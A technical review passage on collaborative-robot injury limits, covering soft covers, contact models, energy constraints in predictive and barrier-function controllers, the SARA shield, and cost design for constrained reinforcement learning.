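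Kirschner and colleagues also tested the held-hand data on a real robot. Moving at 0.1 metres per second, it pressed a screwdriver against claws fixed to a wall. It then did the same with the edge of a circuit board at 0.2 metres per second. The screwdriver left 8 imprints in 16 contacts with bone and the board left 13 in 13, but neither cut the skin. The researchers had chosen postures with effective masses of only 1.5 and 1.9 kg, so the energies were about 0.008 and 0.04 joules. Both were less than half the limits in the table, so the trials did not include contacts close to the limits.

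It is also uncertain how well the animal results apply to people. Heat treatment at slaughter makes pig skin tougher, so the researchers also tested chicken for comparison. The wedge cut pig skin at an average of 1,279 newtons and chicken skin at 93, and the tests cannot show where living human skin falls between them. The evidence for bone is better, because the sheet injured pig bone at roughly 1,000 to 1,800 newtons, similar to most of the fracture forces from an earlier study that clamped dead human fingers in car windows.

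Tests on dead tissue cannot measure pain and do not reliably show bruises. Kirschner and colleagues repeated each drop-test condition three times per impact location, too few for a statistical analysis. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, which reanalyses these data, argues that human injury thresholds are unlikely to be higher than those of pigs, so the limits may well be too high. Thumm and colleagues also apply the held-hand values to the arms, chest and face, which the tests did not cover.

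### Soft covers

A soft cover on the robot acts as a second spring in series with the tissue. The same force passes through both springs, and each stores part of the energy. If the cover has stiffness k_s and never flattens completely, the combined stiffness is k·k_s/(k + k_s), and the permissible speed rises by a factor of √(1 + k/k_s).

A real cover eventually flattens, and the tissue then takes up the rest of the energy alone. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* extends the two-body model to include this. If d_s is the distance by which the cover can compress, the energy balance becomes:

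½μv² = F²/2k + ½k_s d_s², so v_max = √(F_max²/(kμ) + k_s d_s²/μ)

The study used an air-filled cover called AIRSKIN, with a stiffness of 3 newtons per millimetre and 16 mm of travel. It flattens at 48 newtons, after storing 0.384 joules. For the Panda and a held hand, the cover would raise the permissible speed from 0.43 to 0.57 metres per second under the transient limit, and from 0.22 to 0.43 under the quasi-static limit. The gain is larger under the quasi-static limit because that limit allows the tissue to store only a quarter as much energy, while the cover stores the same amount under both.

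The extended formula works only if the impact flattens the cover. At lower speeds, it can give zero force or the square root of a negative number, so a designer should use the combined stiffness instead.

The researchers measured 2,250 collisions with three robots. When the gauge could slide away, a cover that only padded the robot reduced the peak force by 40% on a UR10e and 46% on a KUKA iiwa. The sliding gauge weighed 5.3 kg, almost nine times the effective mass of a hand. The model predicts a larger reduction for a real hand that is free to move, because at the same speed less energy goes into the contact and the cover may not flatten.

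When the gauge could not move, the cover helped less. It reduced the peak force by an average of 6% on the UR10e at its least restrictive safety setting, and by 26 to 32% on the KUKA arm. One likely reason is that the padding makes the force build up more slowly, so the robot's sensors detect the collision later and the motors push for longer.

AIRSKIN also contains pressure sensors that can stop the robot, and they responded to about 2 newtons at the contact point. Switching them on made no difference to the peak force in free collisions but usually lowered it in held collisions, by an amount that depended on how the robot stopped.

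Thin padding can help even if it absorbs little energy, because it spreads the force. In Schneider and colleagues' test, 5 mm of neoprene over the hard cap edge raised the highest passing speed from 60 to 720 mm/s, and foam raised it to 770 mm/s. On three rounded parts of the same robot, where the force limit was reached first, neither material had a clear effect on that speed. A small amount of padding is therefore better used on the edges.

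### Contacts that one mass and one spring cannot describe

A gripper that comes down on a bench may trap both of a worker's hands. If the hands lie side by side and the gripper meets them at the same moment, they act as two parallel springs. In the linear model, each hand takes 71% of the force that one hand would take alone. But a hand compresses by only 3.7 mm before the force reaches the 280-newton limit, so if one hand is 4 mm higher than the other, it can take the full force before the gripper reaches the lower one.

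Thumm and colleagues treat body parts that may touch each other as one larger part and apply the lowest energy limit of the group. They add up the thicknesses because two stacked hands can jam in a gap that a single hand would pass through. Contact at two places on the robot is a different problem, because Khatib's formula for the reflected mass assumes that nothing else touches the arm. A second contact can prevent the joint motion that would have let the arm give way at the first.

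In a glancing blow, the robot also drags the skin sideways over the tendon and bone, which the two-body model leaves out. *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* reports 1,080 such collisions with free pig feet, at 1 to 2 metres per second and at angles of 45 or 70 degrees, where 90 degrees is a direct hit. Cuts, abrasions or tendon injuries occurred in 11% of the collisions at 45 degrees and 19% of those at 70 degrees. The collisions at 45 degrees caused fewer cuts than those at 70 degrees (27 compared with 80) but more abrasions (31 compared with 19).

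Glancing blows took more than twice as much energy as direct hits to break the skin. A limit based on direct hits is therefore stricter for a free hand, although the researchers caution that this may not apply to heavier body parts. In the harshest condition, they saw no cuts or abrasions below 2.68 joules for the wedge, 1.10 for the sheet and 0.78 for the corner. The corner's figure is not a proven safe level, because the lightest pendulum at the lowest speed already carried about 0.7 joules and the corner caused some injuries even at the gentlest settings.

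The model also leaves out sustained pushing by the motors. In the study of soft covers, the researchers estimated each robot's apparent mass from the impulse up to the peak force. For the UR10e, this gave as much as 60 kg in slow collisions with a fixed gauge, compared with a calculated effective mass of 12.5 kg. Motors that keep pushing would produce this pattern, because at low speed the arm has little momentum of its own and the motors supply a larger share of the impulse.

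How a robot stops can lower the first peak in force but prolong the force that follows. When the cover triggered the UR10e's emergency stop, the first peak in held collisions fell by an average of 56% compared with the bare robot. But the arm then stayed pressed against the gauge, whereas it bounced away after the milder safeguard stop. The UR10e's lasting force stayed below the 140-newton limit, but the KUKA iiwa's exceeded it in some tests, even with the cover.

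## How is the limit used as a constraint in model-predictive and related controllers?

A controller sets joint speeds or motor torques, so it needs the force limit as an inequality in those quantities. One version limits how fast a point on the arm approaches a person:

uᵀJ(q)q̇ ≤ v_max(q, u)

Here q̇ is the list of joint speeds, J converts them into the velocity of the point, and u points from the arm towards the person. The permissible speed v_max depends on posture and direction because the reflected mass does. At any one moment, though, posture and direction are fixed, so J, u and v_max are also fixed and the inequality is linear in q̇.

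The other version limits the kinetic energy of the whole arm:

½q̇ᵀM(q)q̇ ≤ E_max

With E_max = F_max²/(2k), this is the total-energy bound, which covers every contact point and direction. For a fixed posture it is a convex quadratic in q̇, meaning that if two sets of joint speeds satisfy the limit, any weighted average of them does too. The linear version is also convex, and solvers handle convex problems reliably and fast enough for a controller that runs a thousand times a second.

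The two versions restrict different motions. For the two-link arm with 4 kg at the elbow and 1 kg at the tip, with its elbow at a right angle and a free chest straight ahead of the forearm, the speed version lets the tip approach the chest at 0.84 metres per second and does not restrict sideways motion. The energy version allows 0.79 metres per second towards the chest and 1.77 sideways, but it needs only one inequality. The speed version needs a direction and an inequality for every part of the arm that might hit someone.

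### Planning several steps ahead

A model-predictive controller applies the limit at every step of its plan. The posture at a later step depends on the commands before it, so J, M and v_max are no longer fixed, and both versions stop being convex.

A state halfway between two permitted states can exceed the speed limit. Suppose a one-metre rod turns about one end, and q is its angle from the posture in which the tip moves straight at a person. The tip then approaches the person at q̇ cos q metres per second. If the limit is 1 metre per second, the rod may turn at 2 radians per second when it is 60 degrees to either side, because cos 60° is one half. Halfway between those two states, the rod is at 0 degrees and still turning at 2 radians per second, so the tip approaches at 2 metres per second, twice the limit.

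The energy version fails in the same way. If the two-link arm has one-metre links and turns at 0.7 radians per second with its elbow locked at 90 degrees to either side, its kinetic energy is 1.47 joules, which is under the chest's limit of 1.57. The average of those two postures is a straight arm, which exceeds the limit with 1.96 joules at the same rate of turn.

The usual remedy is to linearise around the plan from the previous cycle. The controller evaluates J, M and v_max at that plan's postures and treats them as constants, which makes the problem convex again. If the new plan differs too much from the old one, the controller can repeat the calculation with the new postures. For the rod, a posture error of 0.05 radians (3 degrees) changes the approach speed by at most 5% of the tip speed, so a small margin covers it. The controller can use the measured posture for the first command,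 which is the only one it carries out.

Linearising does not guarantee that a permitted command exists. Suppose an arm approaches a hand at 1.39 metres per second, the Panda's limit for a free hand, and the hand is close to a bench where the limit falls to 0.22. If the arm can brake at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 19 cm and about a quarter of a second to slow down. A controller that looks less far ahead may notice the lower limit too late. Predictive controllers can avoid this by requiring every plan to end at rest. If the solver later fails to find a new plan, the arm can follow the rest of the old one to a stop. Written out, such a controller would solve:

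minimise the distance to the goal, summed over steps i = 0 … N

subject to q_(i+1) = q_i + q̇_i Δt, uᵢᵀJ(q_i)q̇_i ≤ v_max(q_i, uᵢ), and q̇_N = 0

It would also include joint and motor limits. The old plan is a safe fallback only if the person does not invalidate it, for example by putting a hand where the controller assumed there was none.

Few predictive controllers seem to use the two-body limit in this way. One likely reason is that a contact limit depends on the body part, the direction and the reflected mass, all of which a predictive controller has to forecast. Matteo Rubagotti's group at Nazarbayev University works on predictive control for workspaces that people and robots share, the subject of a doctoral thesis by Nurbayeva (2024), *Model Predictive Control and Imitation Learning Algorithms for Robot Motion Planning*. The group's *Nonlinear model predictive control with set terminal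 constraint* (2025) requires each plan to finish inside a chosen set of states, which is related to the end-at-rest condition. Its *Deep Imitation Learning of Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Laws* trains neural networks to imitate such a controller. *An NMPC-ECBF Framework for Dynamic Motion Planning and Execution* (2023) builds on speed and separation monitoring, so its robot stays away from people and needs no contact limit.

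The contact limit is more common in controllers that optimise only the next command, where the problem stays convex. Zanella and colleagues describe two from 2015. Rossi and colleagues kept the energy that a collision could dissipate below a threshold while the robot followed a given path. Their optimiser considered every combination of robot link and body region and used spare joints to reduce the reflected mass in the expected direction of impact. Meguenani and colleagues gave the optimiser a quadratic constraint on the transferred energy and adjusted it to the distance between robot and person. They later added the controller's stored potential energy to account for forces after the impact.

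These optimisers can have the braking problem because they do not look ahead. Meguenani and colleagues partly made up for this by making the limit depend on distance, which lets the arm slow down gradually as it gets closer.

### Adding the stopping distance to the contact limit

Speed and separation monitoring already contains a limit that depends on distance. If d is the distance to the person and T_s the robot's stopping time, the approach speed must stay below d/T_s. This limit is generous when the person is far away and falls to zero at contact, whereas v_max is the same at every distance. A controller could use whichever is higher. Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting*, go further and add them:

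v ≤ d/T_s + v_max

The sum is safe because the robot only has to slow to v_max before contact, not stop. Suppose it can brake at a constant rate from its current speed v to a standstill in time T_s. If it starts braking at distance d from the person, the square of its speed at contact is v² − 2vd/T_s. Setting v to the sum turns this into v(2v_max − v), which never exceeds v_max². If the result is negative, the robot stops before it reaches the person.

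Lucci and colleagues illustrate the rule with a robot that has an effective mass of 14 kg and a stopping time of half a second. The body part is an upper arm that cannot move away, with a force limit of 150 newtons and a stiffness of 30 newtons per millimetre, so v_max is 0.23 metres per second. At two distances, the rule gives these speeds in metres per second:

| Distance | d/T_s | v_max | Sum | Result if the robot brakes at once |
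|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mm | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.43 | Contact at 0.12 |
| 400 mm | 0.80 | 0.23 | 1.03 | Stops 14 cm short |

The derivation does not account for a delay before braking. Lucci and colleagues report that each calculation takes about 120 milliseconds and treat that time as part of T_s, but the arm does not brake during the calculation. If the robot in the first row continues at full speed for 120 milliseconds and then brakes over the remaining 380, it reaches the upper arm at 0.28 metres per second. The model predicts about 180 newtons at that speed, which exceeds the limit of 150. A safer version would use only the braking time for T_s and subtract from d the distance the robot covers during the delay.

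The rule also assumes the person is still or moving slowly. A person reaching towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so neither row of the table would hold. Lucci and colleagues suggest enlarging the space treated as occupied by the person by the distance they could move while the robot stops.

To apply the rule to a whole arm, their controller must check every point on each link against every point that a camera assigns to the person. For one link and one camera point, this reduces to finding the minimum of a fourth-degree polynomial, which has an exact solution. If any point is moving too fast, the controller multiplies all the joint speeds by the same factor, which slows the robot without taking it off its path. The calculation takes a few rounds because slowing down can change which point is most critical. In about a million simulated runs, it never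 took more than four rounds, though the researchers have not proved that it always finishes. When the person is less than 50 mm from the robot, the camera cannot tell them apart, and the controller uses v_max alone.

The test robot was an ABB YuMi, a small two-armed robot that already meets the contact limits at full speed, so the limits were cut to a tenth of their normal values to make them restrict its speed. With the rule, the robot's average approach speed was 20% higher than with separation monitoring alone and 460% higher than with the contact limit alone. The 460% figure mostly reflects the artificially low contact limit. The 20% figure may understate the benefit, since the rule could add only a tenth of the usual v_max to the separation limit.

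### Keeping a budget of energy

In the energy tank of Benzi and colleagues, the sum of the robot's kinetic energy and T, the energy the controller may still use, is constant. If the controller keeps T at or above a floor ε, the kinetic energy of a robot that starts at rest can never exceed T(0) − ε.

At each cycle, the controller calculates how much energy the desired force would use. If that would take the energy tank below its minimum, the controller multiplies the force by a factor α, as close to 1 as the minimum allows. This keeps the direction of the force, which matters for tasks such as following a seam.

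In a simulation with a KUKA LWR 4+, the tank started with 5.0 joules and a floor of 3.4, which left a budget of 1.6 joules for motion near a chest. When the shoulders became the closest body part, the controller lowered the floor to 2.5, which raised the budget to 2.5 joules. Late in the movement, the robot's posture and other joint motion had already used up the budget, so it slowed to below the speed limit for the shoulders, which a limit on approach speed would not have made it do.

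The tank also permitted higher speeds than the standard in the simulation, but the comparison isn't fair because the two calculations used different force limits. Benzi and colleagues calculated the standard's speed for the chest, 0.29 metres per second, from a limit of 140 newtons, while their energy budget of 1.6 joules for the tank corresponds to 280 newtons. With a limit of 140 newtons, the tank could have released only 0.39 joules.

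A bigger gap is that the simulation never lowered the budget. If the closest body part changes from the shoulders to the chest, the robot may still have 2.5 joules when the limit drops to 1.6. Setting α to zero removes the driving force, but the robot coasts with the energy it has. To meet the new limit within one millisecond cycle, the motors would have to remove 0.9 joules, which requires 900 watts. Benzi and colleagues leave a proof of safety during such switches to future work.

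Control barrier functions deal with this case more gradually. A barrier function h is positive while the robot is safe and zero at the limit, and the controller restricts how fast h may fall. Califano, Logmans and Roozing (2024), in *Limiting Kinetic Energy through Control Barrier Functions*, set h to K_max − K, where K is the robot's kinetic energy and K_max its limit. They require that h fall no faster than γh, where γ is a positive constant. The rate at which K changes is the power that the motors supply minus the power that goes into lifting the arm, so the condition becomes:

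q̇ᵀ(τ − g) ≤ γ(K_max − K)

Here τ is the list of motor torques, and g is the list of torques that hold the arm up against gravity. For a chest with a limit of 1.57 joules and γ = 10 per second, a robot with 1.07 joules may gain energy at up to 5 watts, and a robot at the limit may gain none.

The inequality is linear in the torques, so in every cycle a safety filter can find the smallest change to the original command that satisfies it. If the power supplied by the original torques τ_nom exceeds the right-hand side by P, the filter subtracts Pq̇/‖q̇‖² from them. This correction always opposes the motion of the joints, like friction. Califano and colleagues prove that the filter only removes energy, whatever controller produced the original command, so a stable controller remains stable without an energy tank. Unlike scaling the force by α, however, the correction may pull the arm off its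 path.

If K_max suddenly drops, the right-hand side becomes negative and the filter makes the robot lose energy. With γ = 10, an excess of 0.9 joules would take about 0.3 seconds to shrink by 95%. A higher γ removes the excess sooner but also lets the robot get closer to its limit before the filter intervenes, which makes the motion more abrupt. The robot still exceeds the new limit for a while, so the controller should slow it in advance if it can.

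The filter accounts for outside pushes only if the robot measures them. Califano and colleagues show that a steady push that supplies a power P_ext can raise the kinetic energy above the limit by P_ext/γ. If a worker pushes the arm along with 20 newtons at half a metre per second, the push supplies 10 watts, and the robot settles 1 joule above its limit with γ = 10 or 0.1 joules above it with γ = 100. An unrecorded 2 kg payload that sinks at the same speed supplies nearly the same power. The researchers tested the filter on a Panda with a step command, a sudden loss of contact and pushes from a person.

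Neither of these methods limits how hard the robot presses on a hand that it has trapped. Once the arm has stopped, q̇ is zero, and the barrier inequality holds for any torque. The same is true of the tank, because a motor that pushes without moving uses no energy in this bookkeeping. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, therefore also count the potential energy in the controller. A common type of controller pulls the arm towards its target as a spring would, and the energy in this virtual spring grows as the arm falls behind. Their controller softens the spring when the total energy approaches a limit. The main factor in its stiffness is:

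r = 1/(1 + (L/β)^a)

L is the total energy, β is a threshold set below the limit, and a sets how sharply the stiffness falls. With a = 10, r is 0.9 when the energy reaches 80% of β and 0.5 when it reaches β. If a person's push gives the arm too much kinetic energy, extra damping resists the motion. The researchers tested the controller on the humanoid robot TALOS, in simulation and on hardware.

Limiting this potential energy does limit the lasting force. If the virtual spring has stiffness K_c at the contact point, a steady force F stores F²/2K_c in it. Keeping that energy below F_max²/2k gives F ≤ F_max√(K_c/k), so the force stays below the limit as long as the virtual spring is softer than the tissue. With a K_c of 2 newtons per millimetre and a hand stiffness of 75, the robot could press with at most 23 newtons, which is far below the 140 that the standard allows but may be too weak for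 some tasks.

An energy limit also does not restrict how quickly the energy arrives. Zanella and colleagues warn that high power during contact can cause sudden, dangerous motion even if the total energy is within bounds. Some controllers add a valve to the tank that limits the power drawn from it. Others use barrier functions on the tank, but Zanella and colleagues note that one such design can strictly cap either the power or the energy, not both.

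### Deciding after contact whether to stop

The same formula can also determine how a robot reacts after it has touched someone. Industrial robots normally stop at every detected contact, including harmless ones. Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024), in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, instead estimate the impact force from F = v√(μk), using the speed and effective mass of the link that made contact. The robot continues if the estimate is below 280 newtons for a free body part or 140 newtons for a trapped one. A slow link near the base can touch a person's arm without interrupting the task, while a fast gripper has to stop.

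They tested this on a UR10e whose pressure-sensitive AIRSKIN cover showed which link had made contact. The robot moved between three hanging buckets of 5.6 kg, the mass that the standard gives for a whole arm, and came down on a force gauge fixed to a table. At 600 mm per second, the task took 14.5 seconds when the robot stopped at every contact, 10 seconds when it estimated the force with half the moving mass up to the struck link, and 8 seconds when it used the reflected mass. The average number of stops fell from eight to six and then four. The difference in time was larger at 400 mm per second, where the task took about 21 seconds when the robot always stopped and 6.3 seconds when it used the reflected mass.

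The gauge readings don't fully support Rustler and colleagues' description of their estimates as conservative. At 400 mm per second the estimate was 175 newtons. The 60 measurements ranged from 40 to 215 newtons, and more than 90% were below the estimate. The estimate treated the gauge as having the mass of a free arm, but the gauge could not move. By this formula, 175 newtons implies a reflected mass of about 4.7 kg for the robot link. With that mass, the held-contact formula gives about 237 newtons, which is more than any of the readings.

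The method cannot reduce the first peak in force, because the robot makes its decision after contact has begun. It can also increase the force after that peak. At 200 mm per second, the estimated impact force for the same link would be about 88 newtons, so the robot would continue even if it had trapped a hand, and the force would rise as the motors kept pushing. The tests hardly covered this danger, because the buckets could swing away and the programmed path lifted the arm off the gauge. A robot that uses these thresholds should probably stop or retreat whenever it might have trapped someone, however low the estimate.

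Using the reflected mass can also make a robot stop more often than the half-mass estimate does, as it did for a simulated KUKA arm at lower speeds. In the postures where this happened, the half-mass estimate was too low, so the robot using it sometimes continued when it should have stopped.

### SARA shield

SARA shield, by Thumm and colleagues, combines a check for trapped body parts with a fallback motion that brings the robot to a stop. It accepts motion commands from any source, including a learned policy, and determines in each control cycle whether the robot may make the next short motion.

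The shield first computes where the person and the robot could be. It takes the measured position of each body part and enlarges it to cover measurement error, delay and any movement at up to 1.6 metres per second. The resulting region, called a reachable set, must contain the body part if the assumptions hold. The shield represents each set as a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because overlap between capsules is quick to check. It does the same for each robot link, allowing for errors in following the planned path.

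The shield checks one step of the robot's intended motion followed by a complete braking manoeuvre along the same path. If this motion passes, the robot carries out the intended step. If it fails, the robot follows the braking manoeuvre that passed in an earlier cycle. Because the robot starts from a standstill, it always has a checked way to stop. The reasoning is the same as for a predictive controller whose plans end at rest, except that the reachable sets also cover what the person might do during the motion.

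The shield divides the combined motion into short time intervals. For every interval, link and body part, one of these conditions must hold:

- The reachable sets of the link and the body part do not overlap, so contact is impossible.
- Contact is possible but the body part can move away, and the link's energy is below the limit for free contact.
- The robot could trap the body part, and the link's energy is below the limit for held contact.

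One interval that fails is enough to reject the whole motion.

A link can trap a body part against something fixed, such as a table, or against another link. The shield rules out clamping where it can, because treating every overlap with the table as possible clamping would slow the robot whenever someone worked there. If the gap between the link and the table is wider than the body part, the link cannot trap it there. The shield uses body dimensions that only 5% of people exceed, so somebody has to tell the system if an unusually large person works beside the robot. Clamping is also impossible if every point on the link is moving away from the surface. Checking only the closest point is not enough, because a link's near end can rise while its far end comes down. The shield also excludes pairs of links that the robot's design keeps apart.

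For the energy check, the shield calculates the arm's kinetic energy as if the joints beyond the struck link were not moving. The speeds of those joints do not affect how fast the struck link approaches, so the result is an upper bound on the energy that matters in the collision.

To measure what this costs in productivity, Thumm and colleagues recorded six people at five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes each. They then simulated a Schunk LWA 4P arm moving back and forth across the same table. For each of the 30 recordings, they calculated how far along its path the robot got compared with a robot that ignored the people. These are the averages for a blunt gripper:

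| Method | Share of unrestricted progress |
|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Always at most 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last possible moment before contact | 59.2% |
| At most 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Speed limit from the reflected mass | 83.4% |
| SARA shield, treating every contact as held | 82.3% |
| SARA shield | 92.6% |

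The fixed speed of 0.25 metres per second is not necessarily safe. At that speed, any robot with an effective mass above 0.64 kg has more kinetic energy than the 0.02 joules that Thumm and colleagues allow for contact between a corner and a held hand.

They attribute the last ten percentage points to detecting clamping. This is puzzling for a blunt gripper, because their limits for blunt shapes are the same whether the body part is free or held, so knowing the type of contact should change nothing. Without the detection, sharp grippers also scored 82.3%, although their limits for held contact are much lower than those for blunt grippers. That version of the simulation may have used the same low limits for every shape, in which case the benefit for a blunt gripper would be smaller than it appears in the table.

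The people in the recordings worked beside a stationary robot, so they had no moving arm to avoid or get used to. Thumm and colleagues therefore also tested the shield on a real arm while a person did the same tasks next to it. With the shield, the robot made 93.7% of its unrestricted progress, compared with 55.9% for the method that stops just before contact. Each shield check took about 0.4 milliseconds in the simulations, and the real controller ran 167 times a second.

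They tested the forces by driving the arm into a gauge with springs for five body parts, using one blunt and three sharp shapes, and took five measurements for each combination. For the sharp shapes, they calculated force limits from the energy limits with F = √(2kE), which gives 55 newtons for a corner on a hand held in place. No reading exceeded its limit. The readings show that the robot kept to its energy limits, but the gauge cannot measure whether a corner at 55 newtons would cut skin. The shield limits only the first peak in force. A separate reaction, triggered by a force sensor within 100 milliseconds, kept the lasting force down in these tests.

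For free contact, the arm struck a pendulum of 1.1 to 6.1 kg with the shield's energy limit set between 0.1 and 0.7 joules. The pendulum never swung high enough to indicate more energy than the limit, but this doesn't establish that the robot stayed under it. A pendulum takes all of the robot's energy only if the collision is perfectly elastic and the two masses are equal. Otherwise, the robot keeps some of the energy or some is lost as heat. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the collisions may not have been elastic, since the readings at higher speeds were well below the limit. The test does show that the energy transferred to a body part that can move away stayed within the limit.

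The formal guarantee depends on assumptions about people and their surroundings. The system must be able to measure the person's position with a known maximum error and delay, and the experiments used motion tracking for this. It also needs a map of everything that could trap a body part, so a crate left on the bench is a hazard until the map includes it. Finally, the guarantee holds only if nobody actively moves into a harmful contact. If a worker swings a hand into the arm, the contact force can exceed the limit even though the robot's motion passed the shield's check.

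## How is the limit used as a cost in reinforcement learning?

SARA shield can stop a learned policy from making a dangerous motion, but a policy trained only to work fast will keep outputting such motions, and the shield will keep braking the arm. Researchers can avoid this by building the limit into the training.

### Rewards, costs and the price of a violation

The simplest method subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the robot breaks the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that a designer cannot tell in advance how large the penalty should be. With too small a penalty the policy learns unsafe behaviour, and with too large a penalty it may learn nothing.

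They recommend a constrained Markov decision process instead. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a budget d. Training looks for the policy π that solves:

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

J_r is the average total reward per episode and J_c the average total cost, where an episode is one attempt at the task. Lagrangian training turns the budget into a price. It maximises J_r − λ(J_c − d), where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, and adjusts the price after each round:

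λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a small step size. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty weight on violations, which rises while the policy is over budget and can fall once the policy is within budget.

Suppose an arm can approach a worker's hand in two ways. The fast approach earns a reward of 10 but exceeds the speed limit by 20%, which adds a cost of 0.2. The slow approach earns 8 and has no cost. If the cost is multiplied by λ and subtracted from the reward, the fast approach scores higher when λ is below 10, because 10 − 0.2λ is then more than 8, and the slow approach scores higher when λ is above 10. With a budget of 0.05 for the average cost, λ rises past 10, the policy slows down, λ falls again and the policy speeds up. The best policy within the budget still breaks the speed limit, using the fast approach in a quarter of all episodes,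 for an average cost of 0.05 and an average reward of 8.5.

Researchers are still working on the swings in the Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to the cost during training. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a control loop and estimates the disturbances that push the cost away from its target. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to give each state its own multiplier. The network makes the swings worse, so the method adds a stabilising penalty. In *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) replace the usual objective for the multiplier because that objective's exact solution jumps between zero and the maximum.

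An older alternative, usually called CPO, comes from *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017). It calculates a new penalty at every update instead of adjusting the previous one. In theory each update satisfies the constraint, but the practical algorithm does so only approximately. Ray and colleagues were surprised to find that CPO performed worse than Lagrangian methods on their benchmark, Safety Gym.

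### Three costs from one speed limit

In the two-body model, force is proportional to speed, so the predicted force divided by the force limit equals v/v_max. A designer can turn this ratio into a cost in at least three ways:

- A yes/no cost is 1 if v is above v_max and 0 otherwise.
- The excess is max(0, v/v_max − 1), so a robot at twice the limit pays 1 and a robot at five times the limit pays 4.
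- The energy ratio is (v/v_max)², which is the transferred energy divided by the energy that the tissue may store.

Yes/no costs are the default in Safety Gym. *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) also uses them to train a policy for the Indy7, a six-jointed arm. The cost is 1 if the arm collides, if the tool enters a forbidden region, if a joint exceeds 80% of its top speed, or if the end of the arm moves faster than 0.5 metres per second. That last threshold is the same for every body part and posture. With the Panda's 5.545 kg, the two-body model predicts 101 newtons at this speed on a free hand and 322 on a held one, so the threshold is strict for the free hand and too loose for the held one.

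A yes/no cost gives a poor training signal far above the limit. Reinforcement learning tries slightly different actions and compares the results. If the arm moves at about five times the limit, every variation has a cost of 1, so the results don't show that slower is better. Near the limit, some trials fall on each side, so their costs differ. The excess gives a useful signal at any speed above the limit. The energy ratio gives one at every speed, but it also penalizes safe motion. At half the limit the cost is still 0.25, so training may slow the robot down without making it safer.

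None of the three costs contains the distance to the person. If they applied everywhere, the robot would have to creep across an empty room. The designer could charge the cost only inside a zone around the person, but then the total depends on how long the robot stays there. Suppose the zone is 20 cm deep, v_max is 0.5 metres per second, and the policy acts 50 times a second. Crossing the zone at a constant speed costs the following, written as cost per step times number of steps:

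| Speed (m/s) | Yes/no | Excess | Energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 × 40 = 10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 × 20 = 20 |
| 1 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 1 × 10 = 10 | 4 × 10 = 40 |
| 2 | 1 × 5 = 5 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 16 × 5 = 80 |

With the yes/no cost, a robot that is already too fast can halve its cost by going twice as fast, because it spends half as long in the zone. The excess rises with speed but levels off, never passing 20 in this example. Only the energy ratio keeps growing in proportion to speed.

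Penalizing only the highest cost in the episode removes this problem, because the total penalty no longer depends on the time spent in the zone. *MDPO* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot hands that handle objects. The method stores the highest cost so far and penalizes only increases above it. If the costs at four steps are 0, 1, 3 and 2, the penalties are 0, 1, 2 and 0, which add up to the maximum cost of 3.

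The limit itself can also depend on distance. Under the rule of Lucci and colleagues, the limit for their example robot falls from 1.03 metres per second at a distance of 400 mm to 0.43 at 100 mm and 0.23 at contact. An arm that keeps moving at 0.8 metres per second would have an excess of 0 at 400 mm, 0.86 at 100 mm and 2.5 at contact. The penalty therefore starts while the arm still has room to brake, and the designer doesn't have to choose a zone.

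### Signals before and after contact

A cost based on predicted force needs only the robot's motion and the person's position, so the simulator can calculate it at every step. A cost based on measured force stays at zero until the robot makes contact. If the arm rushes past a hand and misses by a centimetre, the measured cost is zero but the predicted cost is high, so the policy can learn from the near miss only with the predicted cost.

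When an impact does happen, the measured cost comes many steps after the policy chose its speed. The learning algorithm must then estimate which of the earlier choices caused the force. This usually takes more episodes than learning from a cost applied at the step where the arm was too fast.

Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *GentleHumanoid*, met a related problem when they trained a humanoid robot to hug people and help them stand up. Simulated contact forces arise only when the robot happens to collide with something, so they cover few situations, and they are often noisy. The researchers instead applied artificial spring forces to the shoulders, elbows and hands during training. They also capped the force with which the controller pulls each part towards its target, at a user-chosen value between 5 and 15 newtons. Even on a quarter of a square centimetre, 15 newtons produces a pressure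 of 60 newtons per square centimetre, half the ISO/TS 15066 limit for the chest. They made this comparison for steady pressing, and a fast-moving arm can exceed 15 newtons in the first few milliseconds of contact, whatever the cap on its pull.

Measured force has the advantage of including effects that the two-body model omits, such as the motors' push. In simulation, its accuracy depends on how contact is modeled. Many simulators treat bodies as rigid and calculate force by dividing the impulse by the length of one time step, so the result depends on the step length rather than on tissue stiffness.

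### What an average budget allows

A policy can satisfy its budget and still hit someone very hard. Suppose the robot stays within the speed limit in 99 of 100 episodes and reaches the person at five times the limit in the other. That episode has an excess of 4, so the average excess is 0.04, which is within a budget of 0.05. For a Panda hitting a hand that cannot move away, five times the limit for lasting contact is about 1.1 metres per second, and the model predicts a force of 700 newtons at that speed.

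With the other costs, the average can still be low despite one bad episode in 100. A yes/no cost counted once per episode averages 0.01. With the energy ratio, the bad episode has a cost of 25, but if the other 99 run at half the limit, the average is just under 0.5, which is within a budget of 1. The maximum-cost method of Zhou and colleagues constrains the average of the highest cost in each episode, so it also gives 0.04 here when applied to the excess.

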